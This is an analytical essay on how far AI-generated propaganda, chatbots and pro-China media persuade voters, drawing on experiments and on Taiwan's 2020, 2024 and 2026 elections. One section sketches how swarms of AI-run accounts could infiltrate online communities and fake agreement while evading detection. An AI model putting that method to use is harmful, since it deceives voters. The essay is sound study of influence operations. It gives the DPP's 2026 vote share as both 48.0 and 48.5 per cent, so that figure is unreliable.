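Commentators predicted that AI fakes would cause chaos in the elections of 2023 and 2024. In a 2025 review of those elections, Simon and Altay conclude that the fakes did not have outsized effects and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts but weaker evidence against small effects, because nobody could have detected a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point in an election result and traced it to AI.

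The experiments in which chatbots swayed voters came out after that review, but the sceptics had already conceded some points. In 2023 they set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". By 2025, Simon and Altay had devoted a section to human relationships with AI and accepted that language models are persuasive. But they argued that even romantic partners rarely persuade each other to change their political views, so an artificial friend would probably do no better. They added that getting voters to talk to a chatbot at all is expensive.

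In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts the results of the large British study of 19 chatbots but says AI "isn't even close" to swinging elections. He notes that the participants were paid to chat, whereas in ordinary life people avoid or discount sources they dislike. He worries more that governments and news organisations will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly. Mercier and Altay don't seem to have published responses to the study, so there is no sign that either has changed his mind.

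The British study weakened Simon and Altay's suggestion that language models might persuade best when the evidence supports what they say. They had based it partly on a chatbot that talked people out of false conspiracy theories without weakening their belief in real ones. But some of the most persuasive models in the British study were among the least accurate, as Simon acknowledges.

The chatbot results fit Mercier's theory better than one might expect. He told 80,000 Hours that good arguments can produce the most dramatic changes of mind, and that people are mostly rational when they can talk things through. A chatbot full of facts offers that kind of exchange. But the theory depends on people noticing when the facts are wrong or one-sided, which they often can't do in a nine-minute conversation on an unfamiliar subject.

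So the sceptical case now depends mainly on exposure and attention. It is still strong, and others continue to make it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. It expects AI to help weaker actors most, by making it cheaper to produce content and monitor people. China's military already has ample staff and money, so on that view it has less to gain from cheap text.

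### Coordinated AI agents

The critics' best reply is that AI could solve the exposure problem. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite Eady's null result and treat it as a sign of the limits of human staff, whose posting was slow and expensive and who could test few variations. They expect the Agency's successor to be a "swarm", a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human oversight.

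Such a swarm would map a social network and join selected communities. Its accounts could spend months talking about local food or football, trying out messages and keeping those that work. Then several apparently unconnected members would express the same opinion. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their views more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so a false impression of agreement could sway them even if no single post was persuasive.

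This answers both parts of the sceptics' case. The accounts get around weak demand by going where people already are, and they are familiar to those people by the time they post about politics. Eady and colleagues warn that their estimates might have been different if the Russian posts had reached other kinds of users.

But the evidence for swarms is still limited. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, although the underlying technology is advancing quickly. The 2016 data also give some reason for doubt. Most Russian posts reached people through retweets by accounts they had chosen to follow, which is close to the endorsement a swarm would have to fake, yet no effect was detectable. A swarm would have to do much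 better while competing with the same large volume of news and evading the platforms' detection.

### Repeated exposure and TikTok influencers

Another objection is that propaganda works slowly, through hundreds of small exposures that no single experiment captures. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. Simon and Altay reply that this effect disappears when people distrust the source, but that is less reassuring when the source is hidden. Their better evidence is a field experiment by Minali Aggarwal and colleagues, which showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The adverts affected turnout, but only very slightly. Repetition evidently had little cumulative effect, at least for adverts in a contest that voters already knew well.

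China's image abroad may be easier to change than an American's vote. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, identified 204 accounts of TikTok influencers who praise China but have no open tie to its government. About 10 per cent of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5 per cent of videos from Chinese state media. Even so, pro-China influencers appeared in users' feeds fairly rarely.

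The researchers then built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some people's feeds contained real influencer videos, some contained state media videos, and the rest had nothing about China or politics. Most participants could skip any video, as on the real app. Among them, the influencer videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.17 among those who had to watch every video. State media videos lowered favourability by 0.09, an example of backlash, in which a message turns its audience against the state behind it.

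The contents of the videos probably explain part of the difference. The most effective influencer clips included a travel guide to Chengdu, a clip about a family electric car and an explanation of why China supposedly has no homelessness. The state media clips that did the most harm included ones of marching soldiers and of officials criticising American tariffs. The study's design can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of who presented it, so it is unclear whether influencers would do as well with clips of marching soldiers.

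This is the best sign so far that pro-China content can win over people who are free to scroll past it. In earlier research on the state broadcaster CGTN, the people it persuaded most were the least likely to choose to watch it. In this study, participants watched slightly more of an average influencer video than of clips from popular entertainment accounts. Nothing in the study indicates that the influencer videos were AI-generated, but AI could help make more of them.

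However, the experiment tested four minutes of viewing rather than months of it. Incerti and colleagues estimate that each extra minute of influencer content raised favourability by 0.1, but the effect must level off quickly, because at that rate half an hour would move a viewer from one end of the scale to the other. Nobody knows whether the gain lasted until the next day. People who had watched the influencers were about as likely as other participants to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre, the only action the researchers measured.

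## What experiments and elections in Taiwan show

Most of the experiments have tested Americans or Britons, few of whom think much about China when they vote. Propaganda could work better in Taiwan, where people read Chinese and about 40 per cent of voters support no party, so more of them can be won over. But Taiwanese people also live under the threat of invasion and have heard warnings about Chinese interference for years, which could make them harder to persuade.

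The best evidence on the net effect comes from two experiments around the presidential election of January 2020, neither of which used AI-written text. President Tsai Ing-wen ran for the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which leads the "pan-green" camp that is wary of Beijing. Her main opponent, Han Kuo-yu, whom Beijing preferred, ran for the Kuomintang (KMT), which leads the "pan-blue" camp that favours closer ties.

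### Two weeks of the China Times

*How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) tested whether the China Times, a pro-Beijing newspaper, could win votes for Han. Its owner, Tsai Eng-meng, a billionaire with large businesses in China, bought it in 2008 and said openly that he wanted to promote friendlier views of the mainland. Journalists have since reported that the newspaper receives money and editorial instructions from the Chinese government.

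Four weeks before the vote, Kao surveyed 2,077 Taiwanese adults from an online panel and set aside those who already read the paper regularly. Half of the others got a link to a website with the paper's political news, unaltered and with the source shown. A fifth of them got a link to a site with its entertainment news, and the rest got no site. The political site carried 106 articles, which tended to be positive about Han and China and negative about Tsai and the Hong Kong protesters. Participants with a site got daily reminders for two weeks, and a bonus of about US$5 if they averaged three minutes a day on it. The day after the election, Kao asked how they had voted.

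Many people had been undecided, so support for Han rose in every group. It rose by 7.7 percentage points among people offered no site, 8.7 among those offered entertainment news and 20.3 among those offered political news. Kao compared the political news group with the other two combined and estimated that the political site raised support for Han by 12.2 points. The table shows this estimate and those for each camp.

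| Participants | Voting for Han, in points (95% interval) | Liking for Han relative to Tsai (−18 to 18) | View of China (index, about 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | +12.2 (6.0 to 18.3) | +0.81 | +0.13 |
| Pan-blue | +16.0 (0.9 to 31.1) | +1.43 | +0.30 |
| Nonpartisan | +19.2 (9.0 to 29.4) | +1.55 | +0.28 |
| Pan-green | −0.1 (−3.4 to 3.2) | −0.79 | −0.25 |

The result for nonpartisans is the most reliable. The result for pan-blue votes is less certain because its interval barely excludes zero and it is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. It may also reflect a weaker kind of influence. Han was an unusual candidate, and about 30 per cent of pan-blue participants were undecided a month before the vote, so reading the paper may have only sped up a choice that some of them would have made anyway.

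Pan-green participants reacted against the paper. Their opinion of China got worse, and that result remains statistically significant under the strictest correction. The same articles improved China's image in another part of the electorate. Pan-green participants' votes barely changed, but only one of the 258 who finished the study had planned to vote for Han, so his support among them could hardly have fallen.

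In Kao's model, the effect also shrinks as attention to the election rises, from about 31 points among people who had paid none to close to zero among the most attentive. Kao had not registered this test in advance, but the result fits the American finding that campaigns have trouble persuading people who already know the candidates well.

### Whom the numbers describe

The 12.2-point estimate is the effect on everyone Kao assigned to the political site, whether or not they read it. The supplement to *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* puts the effect at 16.8 points (roughly 8 to 25) for people who averaged at least one minute a day on the site, and 28.0 points (roughly 14 to 42) for those who averaged at least three minutes.

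Kao cautiously interprets the increase from 16.8 to 28.0 points as a sign that more reading persuades more. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a stricter definition of "reader" automatically raises the estimate. The method in effect divides the same 12.2 points by the share of people who count as readers, which a stricter definition makes smaller, and assumes that the site had no effect on anyone else. If reading for two minutes a day also influenced people, 28 points is too high.

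The paper's best-known figure, a "persuasion rate" of 15.9 per cent, estimates the share of people who switched to Han among those who had not planned to vote for him and who then spent at least a minute a day on the site. It is not a share of all participants or of Taiwan's voters.

Kao uses it to estimate that the newspaper won Han about 244,000 extra votes in the whole election, or 1.7 points of his 38.6 per cent. This is probably too high. Kao counts each of about 2 million visits to the paper's website from social media and other sites as a different person, and assumes that someone who followed one link from Facebook was as persuadable as someone who read the paper for two weeks. Even if the paper did win Han that many votes, he still lost badly to Tsai, who won 57.1 per cent.

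### How far to trust the result

Only 949 of the 2,077 participants answered the second survey. Of these, 861 were part of the experiment, and the result on votes comes from the 738 who said they had voted. Half of the people assigned to the political site never opened it, and almost all of them dropped out. The analysis of "everyone assigned" to that site therefore covers almost only people who were willing to read it, while the group with no site was not filtered in this way.

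This could have made the comparison unreliable, but the entertainment group helps address the problem. Those participants had also received a link and daily reminders, and about half of them had ignored the site too. Compared with that group alone, the political news still raised support for Han by 11.6 points. When Kao assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, the effect fell from 12 points to 5. The true average for the full sample is probably between those two figures.

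Kao asked only people who had voted which candidate they chose, and the political site seems to have raised turnout. If it brought out Han sympathisers who would otherwise have stayed at home, part of the 12 points reflects higher turnout among his supporters rather than persuasion, though the extra votes would still have helped him.

Participants might also have given the answers they thought Kao wanted, since the study was full of pro-Han articles. The pan-green participants' reaction is evidence against this, because people trying to please Kao would not have turned against China. Kao also checked indirectly whether people were hiding their true vote and found no sign of it, but the check was too imprecise to rule out that one in ten were.

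The effect remains despite all this, and it's much larger than anything in Eady's study of Russian tweets. The kind of exposure probably explains more of the gap than any difference in how easily Taiwanese voters are persuaded. Kao's participants read a real newspaper for several minutes a day just as they were making up their minds, while most of the American Twitter users had no Russian posts in their feeds. Taiwanese voters may not be unusually easy to persuade, since Kao cites similar persuasion rates for American media: 11.6 per cent for Fox News among non-Republican viewers, and 20 per cent for readers of the Washington Post.

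For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence of what an anonymous account could do. The China Times is a familiar local paper with its own journalists, and people wrote all of its articles. AI text can persuade as well as human propaganda in a survey, but it doesn't come with a newspaper's name and readership. Half the people Kao paid to read the site never opened it, which supports the sceptics' view that getting attention is the hard part. Kao didn't follow up later, so nobody knows whether the warmer view of China outlasted the campaign.

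### A rumour and its rebuttal

In December 2019, other researchers tested something closer to ordinary disinformation by showing Taiwanese citizens a real rumour that Tsai's government was considering leasing Taiping Island to the United States as a military outpost. Taiwan controls the island, a disputed territory in the South China Sea. Early versions of the rumour came from a former KMT legislator's Facebook posts. Taiwan's foreign ministry called the story a complete fabrication in June 2018, but China's defence ministry condemned the supposed plan weeks later.

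The 561 participants formed three roughly equal groups. One saw nothing, one read the rumour, and one read the rumour followed by the foreign ministry's denial. Everyone then rated Beijing and Taiwan's two main parties and placed themselves on a six-point scale from immediate unification to immediate independence.

In the simple comparison, the rumour alone had no significant effect on any of these answers, including those about the DPP, which it accused of selling out the country. The rebuttal raised support for independence among both pan-green and pan-blue participants, and this was the only effect that remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The group that read the rebuttal also thought less of Beijing than the group that read nothing, but that result is less certain. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as party and national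 identity, the rebuttal's effect on views of Beijing was no longer significant, but the rumour's was.

The researchers interpret this as a backlash by people in both camps who felt that their country was under attack. Neither text mentioned China, so if the researchers are right, many Taiwanese connect political rumours with Beijing unprompted. That is plausible, especially a few weeks before an election in which Chinese interference was a major issue. But a government statement about an island that Taiwan controls could also make people think about sovereignty, and so favour independence, without making them angry at China.

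The experiment gives stronger evidence that an official denial can make disinformation backfire in Taiwan than that disinformation backfires on its own. Most rumours circulate without a denial. The rebuttal worked but did not convince everyone, since participants who read it still rated the rumour's credibility above three out of seven on average. The study had fewer than 200 people in each group and its sample leaned pan-green, so it could easily have missed modest effects of the rumour itself.

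Pan-blue voters warmed to China in Kao's study but moved towards independence in this one, perhaps because they saw the material they were reading differently. In Kao's study, they were much less likely than pan-green participants to regard the China Times as "red media", the local term for outlets under Beijing's influence, so they may have read its story as ordinary news. That is much harder to do with a story that the foreign ministry has just called false.

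### Doubts about America, and influence in person

The Taiping Island rumour is part of a wider theme that Taiwanese call "US-scepticism", the idea that the United States is using Taiwan and will abandon it in a war. The theme was common before the 2024 presidential election. It matters militarily because people who expect no help may see less point in fighting.

Surveys link belief in such stories to voting against the DPP, but this is weak evidence that the stories won votes. Pan-blue voters may believe them because they hear them from politicians they already support. People can also doubt Washington for good reasons of their own. In Kao's experiment, two weeks of the China Times did not change whether participants expected China to overtake the United States as the leading superpower, but Kao did not ask whether they expected American help in a war.

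Some analysts think online campaigns matter less than Beijing's personal networks in Taiwan, such as its ties with temples and business groups and the cheap trips to China it offers neighbourhood chiefs. This is plausible, because people know their neighbours and can question them, and Mercier thinks persuasion depends on this. But organisers presumably invite people who are already friendly to China, so testing the claim would require the same kind of random comparison that Kao made for a newspaper.

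### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the DPP's Lai Ching-te won the presidency. Analysts at an Australian research institute had found at least two groups from China trying to interfere in the election with AI-generated presenters, faked paternity tests and supposedly leaked documents. In The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* (2024), they judged that the effect was probably minimal, though they did not measure it, and gave most of the credit to Taiwan's civil society. Until mid-December 2023, AI fakes were also less common than conventionally edited video and audio, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)*.

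Much more AI material circulated before the local elections of 28 November 2026. 洪 (2026) recounts in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* that BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese outlet, found more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP over the previous year. The videos drew tens of millions of views, over half of them in the last four months. One rumour was that President Lai held an American green card and planned to flee in a war. The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs.

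The evidence of a Chinese connection is good but circumstantial. Some of the accounts were linked to a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had already accused of such work. Others claimed to be in Taiwan but wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland and posted mostly during office hours.

AI can help avoid that sort of slip. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a Chinese content farm that accidentally published part of its prompt, which asked for an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the post's editing history. *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (webindia123, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt University research found AI-generated personas promoting pro-Beijing views.

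Some of this material did reach people. Doublethink Lab found that posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts on Threads drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That averages 250,000 views per account, whereas Meta described accounts without followers when Taiwan reported its own list. But a view can last half a second, and one person can account for hundreds of them. Without the kind of feed data that Eady and colleagues had, nobody can tell whether 25 million views were a large or tiny share of what voters saw about politics.

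Much of the disinformation was also local. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that police had handled 251 cases by 16 November, 145 of them involving Taiwanese suspects. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China. Reports made under Taiwan's deepfake law don't provide a better count. The law lets candidates ask the police to examine a suspect video and then demand its removal, but Lin (2026) found in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody had reported an election deepfake this way in three years.

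The DPP, the party under attack, did well. It won 10 of the 22 mayor and magistrate races, twice as many as in 2022, while the KMT won 11 and an independent won one. The DPP also won the island-wide vote, with 48.0 per cent to the KMT's 46.9, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). It had not done so since 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026).

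None of the investigations measured whether the fakes changed any votes, and the election result can't show it either. The DPP might have won the same 48.5 per cent without them, or a backlash against them might have helped it. Wu (2026) reports in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* that the campaign was mostly about local matters such as social welfare. Voters therefore had less reason to think about China than in a presidential race.

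The margins put some limits on what the fakes could have decided. Shen lost Taipei, which the DPP last won in 1994, by 8 points. To cause that loss, the fakes would have had to move about 4 in every 100 voters from him to his opponent, which is unlikely. In Yunlin County, though, the DPP won by 173 votes, with a recount due to start on 7 December. If 87 people had switched sides, the winner would have changed, and no study could detect an effect that small.
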